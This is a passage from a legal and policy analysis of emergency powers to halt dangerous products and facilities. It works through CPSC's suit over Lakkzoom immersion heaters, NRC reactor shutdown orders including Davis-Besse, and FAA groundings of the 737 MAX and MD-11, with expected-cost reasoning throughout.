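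While a section 15 case is under way, the government can ask a court for a preliminary injunction against distribution if CPSC has "reason to believe" that the product is a substantial hazard. Meeting that standard allows CPSC to apply, but the judge can still refuse. An injunction lasts at most 30 days unless the court extends it.

Most cases never reach a hearing, because CPSC and the company negotiate a recall. In CPSC's Fast Track programme, the company starts a recall without waiting for staff to make a preliminary finding of hazard, and CPSC aims to approve the plan within 20 days.

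If the company won't cooperate, CPSC can still warn the public. In *Electric Water Heaters*, the agency urged people to throw away another immersion heater after 29 reports of trouble, including at least 11 fires. The Chinese manufacturer had ignored the agency, so buyers got no refund. A warning is quick, but unlike a recall or a section 12 order, it does not by itself make further sales illegal.

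A warning may also be the agency's last effective step. According to Mondaq's *CPSC Pivots in the Name of Pragmatism*, CPSC warned parents in January 2022 to stop using the Podster, an infant lounge pillow, after two reports of suffocation deaths. The following month it authorised a section 15 case against the manufacturer, Leachco, but later dropped it.

### The Lakkzoom evidence

Lakkzoom heaters are metal tubes about the size of a curling iron that people put in a bath, hot tub or bucket to warm the water. On 22 July 2026, the government sued their Chinese manufacturer and importer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Declaratory and Ancillary Relief* (2026) sets out the evidence. No court has yet tested its allegations, but some are better supported than others.

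| Evidence | What it helps to prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| About 98,000 heaters sold | Many people may be exposed | Nobody knows how many are still in use |
| 235 fire reports since December 2022 | Fires happen in people's hands, as well as in laboratories | CPSC investigated only some of them |
| Three of three heaters emitted flames when run dry | The heater can start a fire quickly | CPSC tested two of the four named models |
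| Both tested models failed a test modelled on UL 499 | The design falls short of an industry standard | The standard is voluntary |
| Rival heaters with a safety cut-off did not ignite and cost about the same | The risk is avoidable, and so "unreasonable" | The government did not identify the rivals or say how many CPSC tested |
| Sellers called the heaters safe and "UL certified" | Buyers were unaware of the danger | The label did warn against use without water |

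For the dry test, CPSC hung each heater 12 inches above layers of cheesecloth and plugged it in. Flames escaped after 59, 64 and 69 seconds, and the cloth caught fire in all three tests within about two and a half minutes. The UL 499 test is similar, except that the heater lies on softwood covered with tissue paper.

Three heaters would be a small sample if faults varied randomly from unit to unit. Even if only 37 percent of all units were faulty, three chosen at random would all be faulty about one time in 20. But the government blames the design, which lacks an adequate device to cut the power when the heater is out of water. A manufacturer could reply, like the maker in the opening hypothetical, that CPSC had tested a bad batch. Testing samples from several production dates would address that objection, but the government didn't describe how CPSC chose its three.

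The partial-immersion tests leave a larger gap. CPSC's protocol called for testing heaters with 25, 45, 62 and 83 percent of their length under water. The government reported fires at 25 percent for both models and at 45 percent for one. It gave no results for the other model at 45 percent, or for either model at the two greater depths. If those heaters did not ignite, the danger begins only when much of the tube is exposed, which would weaken the government's argument that evaporation during a long heating session can start a fire. An official preparing a similar file should include the tests that the product passed, because the defendant will ask for them.

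Several customers also said their heaters caught fire while fully under water. None of the reported tests reproduced this, so either those customers were mistaken or the heaters have a second fault that the government has not explained.

The evidence in the file is weakest on severity. The incidents include a melted bathtub, a destroyed hot tub and a burnt pool liner, but the government describes no death or serious injury. The Act requires only a risk of one, and it is reasonable to infer that risk from a fire that spreads within minutes in a bathroom full of towels. Customer reviews would also miss the worst cases, because people killed in a fire cannot report it. CPSC collects emergency-room records and buys death certificates, so it could have searched both sets of records for immersion heaters and reported the result, even if it found nothing.

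The owners' mistakes do not defeat the case if the government can show that they were foreseeable. The sellers advertised up to three hours of continuous heating, and people are likely to walk away during that time. The instructions were also muddled. One told owners never to leave the heater "plugged in while in water", but the heater is only safe to run when it is in water.

The safer competing heaters are the strongest evidence that the risk is unreasonable. Under the expected-cost rule, H is close to zero for a buyer who can replace a $30 heater with a safer one at a similar price, so even a small chance of a fatal fire justifies a halt. Buyers may need help choosing, though, because the other heater that CPSC warned about caught fire when it was not fully submerged, despite having "AUTOMATIC POWER-OFF" printed on its packaging.

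The government can use the dates of the reports to show that the danger is imminent. About 137 of the 235 reports have come since September 2024, roughly six a month, compared with about five a month before then.

### Three and a half years before the suit

Customers began reporting fires in late 2022, and the government sued 43 months later. It is unclear how much of that delay was CPSC's fault, because customers posted their complaints on a shopping platform and the government hasn't said when the agency learned of them. Distributors must tell CPSC immediately about a product that creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury, so the Amazon ruling strengthens CPSC's argument that platforms that store and ship other companies' goods must pass on such complaints.

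On the day of the suit, CPSC (2026) told owners to stop using the heaters and dispose of them. In court, the government requested only permanent relief: a declaration, an end to sales and imports, notices to buyers, and a recall with full refunds. To stop sales while the case continues, it would have to request a temporary order separately. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026. If the warning had no effect and reported fires continued at six a month, there would be about 27 more in four and a half months.

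Arnold & Porter also questions the practical effect of a victory, since it is unclear whether either defendant has a presence in the United States. An order would still have some force because nobody, including American platforms, may sell a product that is subject to one, but refunds depend on reaching someone who can pay. Section 12 also allows suits against distributors, so after the Amazon ruling the government has a better chance of bringing in the platform that shipped the product.

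### The all-terrain vehicle case

Most of the delay in the 1987 case also came before the suit. All-terrain vehicles (ATVs), many of them three-wheelers, were killing riders, including children. In May 1985, when CPSC had reports of 161 deaths, it listed a section 12 suit among its options. By November 1986, it had documented 644 deaths (CPSC, 1987). The next month, according to Cycle World's *CPSC vs. ATVs*, the commissioners reportedly voted in a secret meeting to seek a recall of all three-wheelers and asked the Justice Department to review the case.

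The government sued on 30 December 1987 and settled the same day (D.C. Circuit, *Consumer Federation of America v. Consumer Product Safety Com'n*). The manufacturers agreed to stop selling three-wheelers and to train owners of four-wheelers, but did not have to buy back any vehicles (Los Angeles Times, *Makers to End Sales of 3-Wheel ATVs and Give Safety Training*). The Los Angeles Times reported 20 deaths a month, which implies about 240 in the year between the vote and the suit (*Safety Panel Confirms 3-Wheel ATV Ban*). Ending sales earlier would have prevented only some of these deaths, because so many ATVs were already in use.

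### Why the power lay unused

The Congressional Research Service suggests that CPSC rarely used section 12 because an imminent hazard is harder to prove than a substantial one and the remedies are similar. Negotiated recalls were also easier. The few earlier suits set little precedent. Cases over baseball pitching machines and ATVs ended in settlements, and the only ruling in a case over a fairground ride called the Zipper was that the ride was a consumer product. In 2014, agency officials told congressional auditors that CPSC had tried to use the power just once, unsuccessfully, against lawn darts in 1986, apparently overlooking the ATV suit.

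Negotiation works less well when the seller is abroad and doesn't answer letters. CPSC's plan for 2026 gave priority to imminent hazard suits against companies unwilling to conduct a recall, and the agency set up a task force to find suitable cases. The threat of a suit may also affect companies that do negotiate. Potomac Law Group's *New CPSC Takes Shape* argues that a company resisting a recall can no longer assume that the worst outcome is an administrative order years away.

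Having to persuade a judge probably discouraged some suits, but it is unlikely to be the main explanation. EPA can suspend a pesticide without asking a judge, and it also issued no emergency orders for almost 40 years.

### Should a judge decide first?

Requiring a court's approval first protects companies from mistaken halts. The defendant can normally answer the evidence before it loses sales, and the agency cannot win merely by showing that its view was reasonable. Unlike the judges in the dinoseb case, the judge can also fit the remedy to the danger, for example by ordering repairs instead of a ban.

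The main objection is that people may be hurt while the agency prepares its case and the judge considers it. How much this matters depends on how fast the harm occurs. If a court took two weeks to issue a temporary order against the Lakkzoom heaters, about three more fires would be reported at the earlier rate. That is a modest harm to accept for an independent check, and two weeks is short compared with the 43 months before the suit. For a danger that could kill hundreds of people in an afternoon, two weeks would be far too long.

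The 2008 amendment is a reasonable compromise because the agency can stop distribution as soon as it sues, and a judge then decides whether the agency was right. But Congress set no deadline for the judge's decision, so a company could lose years of sales under an order that no court had examined. A legislature copying this design should make the agency's order expire after a few weeks unless a judge extends it, which would also push the agency to ask for temporary relief at the start.

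## Ordering a nuclear reactor to shut down

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a reactor without a judge's approval, on evidence too weak to win an ordinary lawsuit. It doesn't have to show that an accident is likely. A reactor's licence depends on the NRC's confidence in its safety case, the calculations, inspections and procedures meant to keep the plant safe, so a serious gap in the safety case can justify a shutdown. In 1979, the NRC closed five reactors over an arithmetic error. In 2001, its staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, then let the plant run for nearly seven weeks past the draft's deadline. After the plant shut down, its owner found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's steel lid.

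### How an order takes effect

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a reactor to shut down under section 2.202 of its rules (10 CFR 2.202). Under the eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, the NRC must state in the order which violations or "potentially hazardous conditions" justify it, what the licence holder must do, and when the order takes effect. The licence holder can usually contest the order before that date. But the NRC can make the order effective immediately, stating its reasons, if public health, safety or interest requires it or if a violation was wilful.

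A wilful violation is enough by itself to justify ordering a shutdown without first holding a hearing, even if nothing dangerous has happened. Two industry groups asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to drop this ground because a deliberate violation is not always urgent. The NRC declined to consider the change in its 2015 rule, but noted elsewhere in the document that its whole system depends on licensees acting honestly. That is a fair reason to treat deceit as serious, but a weaker reason to act before a hearing when the deceit concerns something minor.

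| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| The order takes effect | At once, or within the hours it allows |
| The licensee files a sworn answer and may demand a hearing | Within 20 days, unless the order sets another period |
| The licensee asks the presiding officer to set aside the immediate effect | With the answer, or earlier |
| NRC staff reply | Within 5 days of receiving the request |
| The presiding officer rules on the immediate effect | Usually within 15 days of receiving the request |
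| The full hearing on the order takes place | "Expeditiously", unless there is good cause for delay |

A licensee that files on the first day can expect a ruling in a little over two weeks, while one that uses all 20 days will wait about five weeks. The licensee must argue its case without subpoenas or any right to see the staff's files, although the presiding officer may hear live witnesses.

The order stays in force while the licensee challenges it, and the presiding officer has no power to pause it. Even if the officer rules for the licensee, the decision goes to the NRC's commissioners and has no effect until they act. The rule sets no deadline for them, so the licensee could lose weeks of output after a ruling in its favor.

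### Adequate evidence

In 2005, the NRC's hearing board set out a two-part test in a case about the Safety Light Corporation's site in Bloomsburg, Pennsylvania. The staff must have adequate evidence that:

- the licensee violated an NRC requirement, and
- the violation was wilful, or poses a risk to public health, safety or interest that requires immediate action.

Adequate evidence must be reliable and substantial, but it can be less than a preponderance of the evidence. The board's test fits an order based on a violation, but the rule also covers hazardous conditions that violate no requirement. For those, the staff presumably need adequate evidence of the hazard instead.

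When the NRC proposed this standard in *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* (1990), it compared adequate evidence to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. The staff must have reasonably trustworthy information that would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe that the charges are true or that the action is necessary. A sworn statement from one knowledgeable official can be enough, even if that official saw nothing first-hand. The presiding officer does not weigh the staff's evidence against the licensee's, and must draw every inference in the staff's favour.

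The NRC took this standard from court cases about companies that agencies had suspended from bidding for government contracts. Courts had accepted it because the government had significant interests at stake and was unlikely to suspend a company by mistake. The NRC said the same considerations applied to its own orders. The public has an obvious interest in preventing nuclear accidents, but the NRC did not explain why its orders would rarely be mistaken.

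Until 2015, the rule caused some confusion about who bore the burden of persuasion. A licensee must show that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error", and an NRC judge pointed out that this could be read as making the licensee prove its case. The NRC then amended the rule to confirm that its staff bears the burden of persuasion on both the grounds for the order and the need for it to take effect immediately.

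The staff's burden is lighter than it sounds if the presiding officer must draw every inference in their favour, because they can then meet it with evidence that the licensee has answered fairly well. The two equally convincing laboratory reports in the heater example would easily be enough. But the instruction about inferences comes from the 1990 explanation and isn't in the rule itself. A licensee could reasonably argue that requiring the staff to persuade the presiding officer means little if he has to favour them when weighing the evidence.

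Adequate evidence is enough only to keep the reactor shut for now. At the full hearing, the staff would have to support the order by a preponderance of the evidence under *Steadman*.

### Losing confidence in the safety case

The NRC may license a reactor only if it has reasonable assurance that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety. According to the NRC's Inspector General in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), the agency can also take enforcement action whenever it lacks that assurance.

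This makes the harm test unusually easy to meet. The staff need adequate evidence of a serious gap in the safety case, but they don't need to show that an accident is likely. The FDA can similarly put a drug trial on hold because it knows too little about the risk. The main difference is that a reactor is already supplying electricity when the NRC shuts it down, so a mistaken shutdown usually costs more than a delayed trial.

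Every safety case has gaps, which raises the worry that the NRC could close any reactor it liked. Its rules do little to prevent this. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had no specific guidance on when to close a plant that might be dangerous despite complying with its requirements, or on how good the evidence of danger had to be. In practice, the NRC has rarely closed reactors, and the evidence in the cases below was specific.

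### Five reactors and a calculation error

On 13 March 1979, the NRC ordered the owners of Beaver Valley 1, FitzPatrick, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 to shut down the reactors within 48 hours. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used the same computer program at all five reactors to check whether pipes could survive an earthquake. The program added the loads from horizontal and vertical shaking with their plus and minus signs, so one could cancel the other.

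Suppose horizontal shaking puts a load of 10 on a pipe support, and vertical shaking puts a load of 8 on it in the opposite direction. The program would calculate a load of 2. In a real earthquake, the two peaks may not occur at the same time or in opposite directions, so engineers should add the sizes of the loads, which gives 18, or take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 13. A support designed for a load of 2 might break.

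The error came to light by accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979), a valve maker had printed the wrong weight on its drawings. When engineers corrected the weight and recalculated the stresses at Beaver Valley with a newer program, some stresses came out much higher. The commission's staff learned the reason on 8 March and went to Stone & Webster's offices to check the designs. They found several places at Beaver Valley where the stress exceeded the allowed limit.

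They had no such results for Surry. In his order for Surry 1, Denton (1979), the NRC's director of reactor regulation, relied on Stone & Webster's confirmation that it had used the same version of the program there. He inferred that a similar problem was likely and could be widespread enough to defeat the plant's backup systems as well. He did not estimate the chance of an earthquake.

The owners had not necessarily broken any rule when they built the plants. In a letter about the orders, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission called the calculations "not in accord with proven and generally accepted engineering practice". But after a hearing later that year, the agency acknowledged that it had no specific guidance on combining earthquake loads when it first reviewed the designs, and that industry practice had varied.

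The shutdown was expensive, although two of the five reactors were already idle, Surry 2 for repairs and Beaver Valley because its owner had stopped it on 9 March. Engineers had to review more than 200 computer runs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's best-case forecast was that the reactors would restart between the end of April and early June. A damaging earthquake during those weeks was improbable, so an official applying the expected-cost rule might have let the plants run during the review.

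The best argument for the orders is that an earthquake would have shaken all the pipes at once. Backup systems make a reactor safe only if they are unlikely to fail together. Once the NRC knew that the same error might affect all of them, it could no longer rely on the calculation that made a meltdown seem unlikely.

In 1983, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down within 30 days so that their owners could inspect the cooling pipes, after experts reported dangerous cracking in at least 11 other reactors (The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*). The 30-day deadline made these orders less drastic than those of 1979, but in both cases the NRC inferred a risk from faults found at other reactors.

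### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after discovering that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. It did not need to find a fault in the equipment. A reactor's safety case assumes that somebody in the control room is awake to respond when a pump fails or a pipe breaks, and the NRC could no longer accept that assumption at Peach Bottom. It issued the order even though nobody could say how likely sleeping operators were to cause a meltdown.

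GAO counted this as the NRC's only enforcement order to shut down an operating plant between the mid-1970s and 2004. That seems inconsistent with the orders of 1979 and 1983, unless GAO counted only orders that responded to misconduct.

### Davis-Besse: the order that was never issued

The lid of the Davis-Besse reactor had 69 metal tubes, called nozzles, welded into it to guide the control rods. In early 2001, operators of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around similar nozzles. If such a crack went all the way round, pressure could shoot the nozzle out of the lid and let cooling water escape. In August, the NRC asked the owners of the 12 most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

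FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. The plant was one of seven built by the same manufacturer. Inspections had found cracked nozzles at all six of the others. FirstEnergy sent photographs of its reactor's lid from earlier shutdowns, but they were too poor to show whether its nozzles were cracked.

In November, the NRC's director of reactor regulation sent his superiors a draft order to shut the plant down by 31 December. He based the order on a potentially hazardous condition and wrote that FirstEnergy had not given an adequate basis for running any longer. The NRC's lawyers had no objection. On 27 November, a senior manager telephoned FirstEnergy's president and asked whether the company could do anything to make the order unnecessary. FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until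 then, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed.

The staff met the next day and voted on whether to accept the offer or issue the order. Three voted for the order. The manager running the meeting then called a second vote on whether they thought a nozzle would be ejected, or some other serious event would occur, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely, and the NRC dropped the order.

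The second question changed the harm test. The draft order was based on FirstEnergy's failure to show that the plant was safe, but the staff were now asking whether an accident was likely within about eleven weeks. Almost any reactor would pass that test, even a very badly run one.

FirstEnergy shut the plant down on 16 February and found cracks in five nozzles. In March, it found that boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the reaction, had leaked and dissolved a cavity in the lid beside one of the cracked nozzles. The cavity was about five inches long and went through six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held in the cooling water. The lining was not designed to hold the water's pressure, and it had begun to bulge.

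### What the staff thought they had to prove

The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had informally adopted "an unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof of a safety problem". Many staff members told investigators they were unwilling to act against a licensee without absolute proof of a violation. One senior official said litigation was so burdensome that the agency tried to prepare for a guaranteed win. GAO called the result a Catch-22, because the NRC could get proof of a leak only by closing the plant and inspecting it.

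NRC chairman Meserve (2003), writing for all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, rejected the finding. He replied that an order based on a lack of reasonable assurance does not require absolute proof, and that the staff had never thought it did. They needed a confirmed leak only to base the order on a licence violation, which they did not plan to do. He added that they would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date.

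Meserve was right about the law, but that does not rebut what the staff told the investigators. The director said he had never been ready to issue the order because he lacked a regulatory basis. Meserve replied that no senior colleague remembered the director raising such doubts. On either account, some officials believed they needed much more evidence than the low written standard required. An agency that wants its staff to use a low standard should give them examples of evidence that meets it. GAO recommended specific guidance on shutdowns, and the NRC answered that it already had enough guidance.

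The staff could probably have proved a violation too. The licence allowed no leakage through the nozzles and required the plant to shut down within 30 hours if any was found. All six sister reactors had leaked. If someone started with no view about how common such leaks were, treating every rate as equally likely, six leaks in six reactors would raise the chance of a leak in the seventh to seven in eight. That calculation assumes the reactors were alike, which FirstEnergy disputed without convincing the staff. But FirstEnergy itself estimated that between one and nine nozzles were leaking. A reasonably cautious person would surely have believed there was a leak.

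The staff also had trouble justifying the deadline of 31 December. They had picked it because it gave owners five months to arrange inspections, and they had no good answer when the commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be more dangerous on 5 January. They could have said that the plant already lacked an adequate safety case and that the date was a grace period. An official who sets a deadline for practical reasons should say so in the order, or he may have to defend it as a scientific finding.

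Cost probably also mattered, though how much is disputed. The Inspector General found that a wish to save FirstEnergy money was a large part of the reason for the decision. Meserve said that the NRC considers cost only after it is satisfied about safety, and GAO found no records that settled the matter. One engineer thought the country had only two sets of the necessary inspection equipment, so a plant closed in December might have sat idle for six weeks waiting for one. The wait would have been expensive, but an idle reactor is much less dangerous than a running one.

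### What the risk estimate left out

In estimating the risk of waiting, the NRC put the chance that a nozzle would fail and release cooling water at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a leak would damage the reactor's core at about 1 in 370. Together, these added about 1 in 18,500 a year to the plant's normal risk of core damage, roughly doubling it. Under its guidance for licence changes, the NRC would generally refuse any change that added more than 1 in 100,000 a year.

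The NRC put the added risk from the extra seven weeks at about 1 in 200,000, though a simple proportion of the annual figure gives about 1 in 140,000. The guidance for temporary changes suggested a limit of 1 in 2 million. Officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it was brief and they had allowed higher risks at other plants. They also disputed having used this figure, but GAO found no records to support them.

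Under the expected-cost rule, even this excessive risk was a weak reason to close the plant early, and waiting was defensible on the NRC's figures. At a risk of 1 in 200,000, an early shutdown is worthwhile only if the accident would cost more than 200,000 times as much as the shutdown. If closing early cost $10 million, the accident would have to cost more than $2 trillion.

The estimate left out the corrosion. GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, said the NRC should have expected it because French plants had already had similar problems. They also thought the estimate was so uncertain that its value was questionable. Meserve objected that critics were judging the staff in hindsight. The cracks were within the range the staff had predicted, and none was an immediate danger.

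That is a good defence of the individual engineers but a weaker one of the decision. The engineers were also relying on FirstEnergy for information, and a jury later convicted David Geisen, a former plant employee, of making false statements to the NRC. But a risk estimate covers only the dangers somebody thought to include, and nobody had properly inspected the lid. FirstEnergy found the hole while repairing cracks, which is a good reason to insist on an inspection even when the known danger looks small.

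The test of reasonable assurance is useful when a safety case has a large gap, because the regulator can't trust a probability calculated from the rest of the case. But the test also has a drawback that the NRC's critics tend to overlook. If staff had closed Davis-Besse in December and found only small cracks, the same evidence would have looked like a poor reason to shut a power station in winter.

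### France and Japan acted earlier

French and Japanese authorities treated nozzle cracks as a serious problem years before the NRC did. According to GAO, France required thorough inspections at every refuelling shutdown, and more frequent ones at any reactor with signs of cracking. Those inspections were so expensive that owners replaced the lids instead. Japan replaced the lids it considered most vulnerable before anyone had found a crack in them.

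The NRC knew about the French experience. In a 1994 memo, it accepted that leaks could corrode a lid, but cited analyses suggesting that corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the structure. It concluded that cracking was not a short-term safety issue. That conclusion depended on inspectors finding a leak within six years, which they failed to do at Davis-Besse.

Some of the lids replaced in Japan might have lasted many more years, but inspecting or replacing a lid during a planned shutdown costs much less than closing a reactor without warning. A regulator that requires inspections early can get its evidence without an emergency order, and is less likely to have to argue about whether cracks at six reactors are enough evidence to close a seventh.

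### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The rule on immediate orders has changed little so far. The eCFR text of 9 July 2026 still contains the adequate-evidence standard and the burdens confirmed in 2015. An amendment of 30 March 2026 appears to have added only references to part 53, a new set of licensing rules for reactors.

A larger change may follow, because in May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. According to CATF's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*, the NRC had nine months to propose new rules and eighteen months to make them final. The second deadline fell in November 2026, so anyone drafting or contesting an order should check the current text of section 2.202 before relying on the July version.

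## Grounding aircraft and clearing mines

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground every aircraft of a design because one of them failed. It did so in November 2025, four days after a crash, before anyone had established the cause. The NRC, by contrast, did not close Davis-Besse even though nozzles had cracked at six sister plants. A federal mine inspector can order miners out of a dangerous area within minutes, on his own authority. Unlike the CPSC, neither the FAA nor a mine inspector has to go to court first.

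### From one aircraft to the fleet

The FAA usually responds to a dangerous fault with an airworthiness directive, a binding rule for a type of aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. According to eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the agency issues one when it finds that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design". Anyone who ignores a directive commits a new violation with every flight.

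The word "likely" refers to whether other aircraft share the fault, not to the chance of a crash. Suppose a bracket breaks on one aircraft because its designers made it too thin. Every aircraft of that design has the same bracket, so one break can justify a directive for all of them, even if only one bracket in a thousand would break in the next year. If a mechanic had damaged the bracket with a drill, the break would be poor evidence about the rest of the fleet. The inference from one aircraft to the others is therefore only as good as the reasons for blaming the design, and it is strongest for exact copies, such as copies of one AI model.

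The regulation doesn't say how dangerous a condition must be to count as unsafe. A draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* offers guidelines for large aircraft, including one of three expected deaths over the fleet's remaining life. For aircraft carrying fewer than 150 people, the figure is 0.02 "weighted events", meaning expected accidents multiplied by the share of occupants killed. Engineers also check whether the risk to any one person on board exceeds one in 10 million per flight hour.

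In the handbook's worked example, the entertainment control units on an imaginary airliner have short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight hours. At that rate, engineers expect about nine more over the fleet's remaining 33 years. They put the chance that a short circuit leads to a crash at 0.5 percent, partly by assuming that one in 20 units that burn through their cases starts an uncontrolled fire. A crash would kill 68 percent of those on board. Multiplying these figures (9 × 0.005 × 0.68) gives about 0.03 weighted events, which exceeds the guideline.

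The chance of even one crash in those 33 years is about 4 percent, yet the handbook recommends a directive. This low threshold applies to ordering a repair after public comment. To decide how urgently to act, engineers also estimate how long the fleet can keep flying before the accumulated risk becomes too high.

The FAA can issue a rule without first asking for public comments if the danger is too urgent to wait. The Administrative Procedure Act allows this for "good cause", and eCFR's *May FAA change its regulations without first issuing an ANPRM or NPRM?* gives a safety emergency as an example. The agency sends an emergency directive directly to known owners and operators. Until the agency publishes the directive, it binds only those who actually receive it, according to FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives*. The FAA asks for comments when it publishes the directive, and the aircraft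 may already be grounded by then.

An airworthiness directive is a rule, not an order against one company, so no trial-type hearing follows and the preponderance standard from *Steadman* doesn't apply. An owner who thinks the directive is excessive can propose another way to deal with the fault, but needs the FAA's approval to use it.

### The 737 MAX: three days in March 2019

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that changed the flight manual but let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

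The next day, the FAA told other regulators in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) that it had no data "to draw any conclusions or take any actions". It counted 74 of the aircraft on the US register and 387 worldwide. It also said it expected to require changes by April to MCAS, a flight-control system that could push the nose down automatically.

The FAA had already decided that the design needed changing. It still didn't know whether MCAS had caused the second crash, but the crash was some evidence that a revised manual was not keeping people safe while Boeing finished the new software.

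The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended all flights on 12 March, on much the same evidence. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2019) said that similar causes "cannot be excluded" and called the suspension an interim action until more information was available. The European Court of Justice required stronger evidence than this before Italy could ban an authorised maize, but Italy could not cite any fatal accidents.

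On 13 March, the FAA grounded the aircraft too. According to the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), investigators had learned from the wreckage how the crashed aircraft was configured just after take-off. This and better satellite data about its flight path pointed to "some similarities" with the Lion Air crash and "the possibility of a shared cause". Regulators and airlines in dozens of countries had already acted, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). Boeing (2019) recommended a worldwide suspension that day, while saying it had full confidence in the aircraft.

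The FAA issued an emergency order rather than an airworthiness directive. It can issue such orders immediately when it determines that an emergency exists related to safety in air commerce. It doesn't have to find that a fault is likely to exist in other aircraft, so a possible shared cause was enough. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court.

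AP (2023) reported an finding by the Transportation Department's inspector general that individual FAA engineers in Seattle had recommended grounding the aircraft sooner because the two accidents looked alike. One engineer made a preliminary estimate that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow. An official said this suggested a 25 percent chance of an accident within 60 days if the aircraft stayed unchanged. The agency did not finish or review the estimate because it lacked detailed flight data.

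At 25 percent, the expected-cost rule favours a 60-day grounding if a crash would be more than four times as bad as the grounding. For 74 aircraft, with more than 150 lives at stake in a typical flight, that seems an easy condition to meet. (The estimate may have covered the world fleet. If so, the risk from US aircraft was lower, but so was the cost of halting only them.)

The three-day wait added less risk. If the danger was constant, a 25 percent chance over 60 days works out at about 1.4 percent over three days. The FAA also had real grounds for doubt. According to the inspector general's report, quoted in AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, officials received raw flight data on 11 March but could not properly compare it with the Lion Air data, and they were also receiving information that the crash might not be related to MCAS.

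Those doubts are a better reason to lift a grounding quickly than to delay one. If the flight data had ruled out MCAS on 13 March, airlines would have lost only a few days of flights from a grounding on 11 March. The inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it makes such decisions, and the agency agreed, according to HSToday. Written reasons on 11 March would at least have shown whether officials thought the risk was low or were waiting for certainty about the cause.

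The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA signed its *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020) on 18 November 2020, and the rescission took effect for existing US aircraft when the agency published a new airworthiness directive requiring corrective action before further flight. Airlines also had to retrain pilots and carry out maintenance, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020). Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion. Because of the defect, Boeing would have incurred much of that cost whenever regulators acted, so the estimate is a poor measure of the cost of three more days on the ground.

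### The MD-11: one crash and an unknown cause

On 4 November 2025, the left engine and the pylon attaching it to the wing broke off a UPS MD-11 cargo jet during takeoff from Louisville. The crash killed 15 people. UPS grounded its MD-11s before the FAA acted, according to AVweb's *FAA Grounds the MD-11*.

On 8 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive that barred every MD-11 from flying until its owner had inspected and repaired it by an approved method. The agency estimated in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) that the directive affected 109 US aircraft. It acknowledged that the cause was still under investigation and cited no evidence beyond the accident, but determined that the unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop in other MD-11s.

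Six days later, the FAA added the DC-10 and MD-10, older models with similar engine-pylon structures, bringing the total to 167 US aircraft. The regulation refers to "the same type design", but the FAA's stated reason was that the designs were similar. Drafters who want to let a regulator do this should specify how similar two designs must be.

One detached engine is fairly weak evidence about a fleet, since a bad repair to that aircraft could also explain it. Later findings supported the FAA. AirlineGeeks' *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Flights* (2026) reports that investigators found metal fatigue in the pylon. Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review* reports that they also disclosed a 2011 warning from Boeing to operators about a structural part that had failed on three other aircraft. The same part was cracked on the UPS jet. Three earlier failures are much better evidence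 of a common fault than one crash, so the FAA should have cited the warning if it knew of it by 8 November.

The FAA also wrote that it had no definitive data on the cost of the inspections and repairs. EPA lost the dinoseb case over a similar gap, but the FAA's regulation, unlike the pesticide statute, doesn't require the agency to weigh benefits.

In April 2026, Kentucky congressman McGarvey (2026) urged the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently. The agency instead approved Boeing's repair protocol in May, and FedEx resumed MD-11 flights on the 10th. FedEx had said the grounding could cost it up to $175 million, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*. That is about $6 million for each of its 29 MD-11s. Reuters' *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026) reports that most were back in service by 30 September. UPS had retired its MD-11s in January, so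 the temporary halt became permanent for its fleet without a final finding against the aircraft.

| | 737 MAX | MD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes before the grounding | Two, 132 days apart | One |
| Time from latest crash to grounding | 3 days | 4 days |
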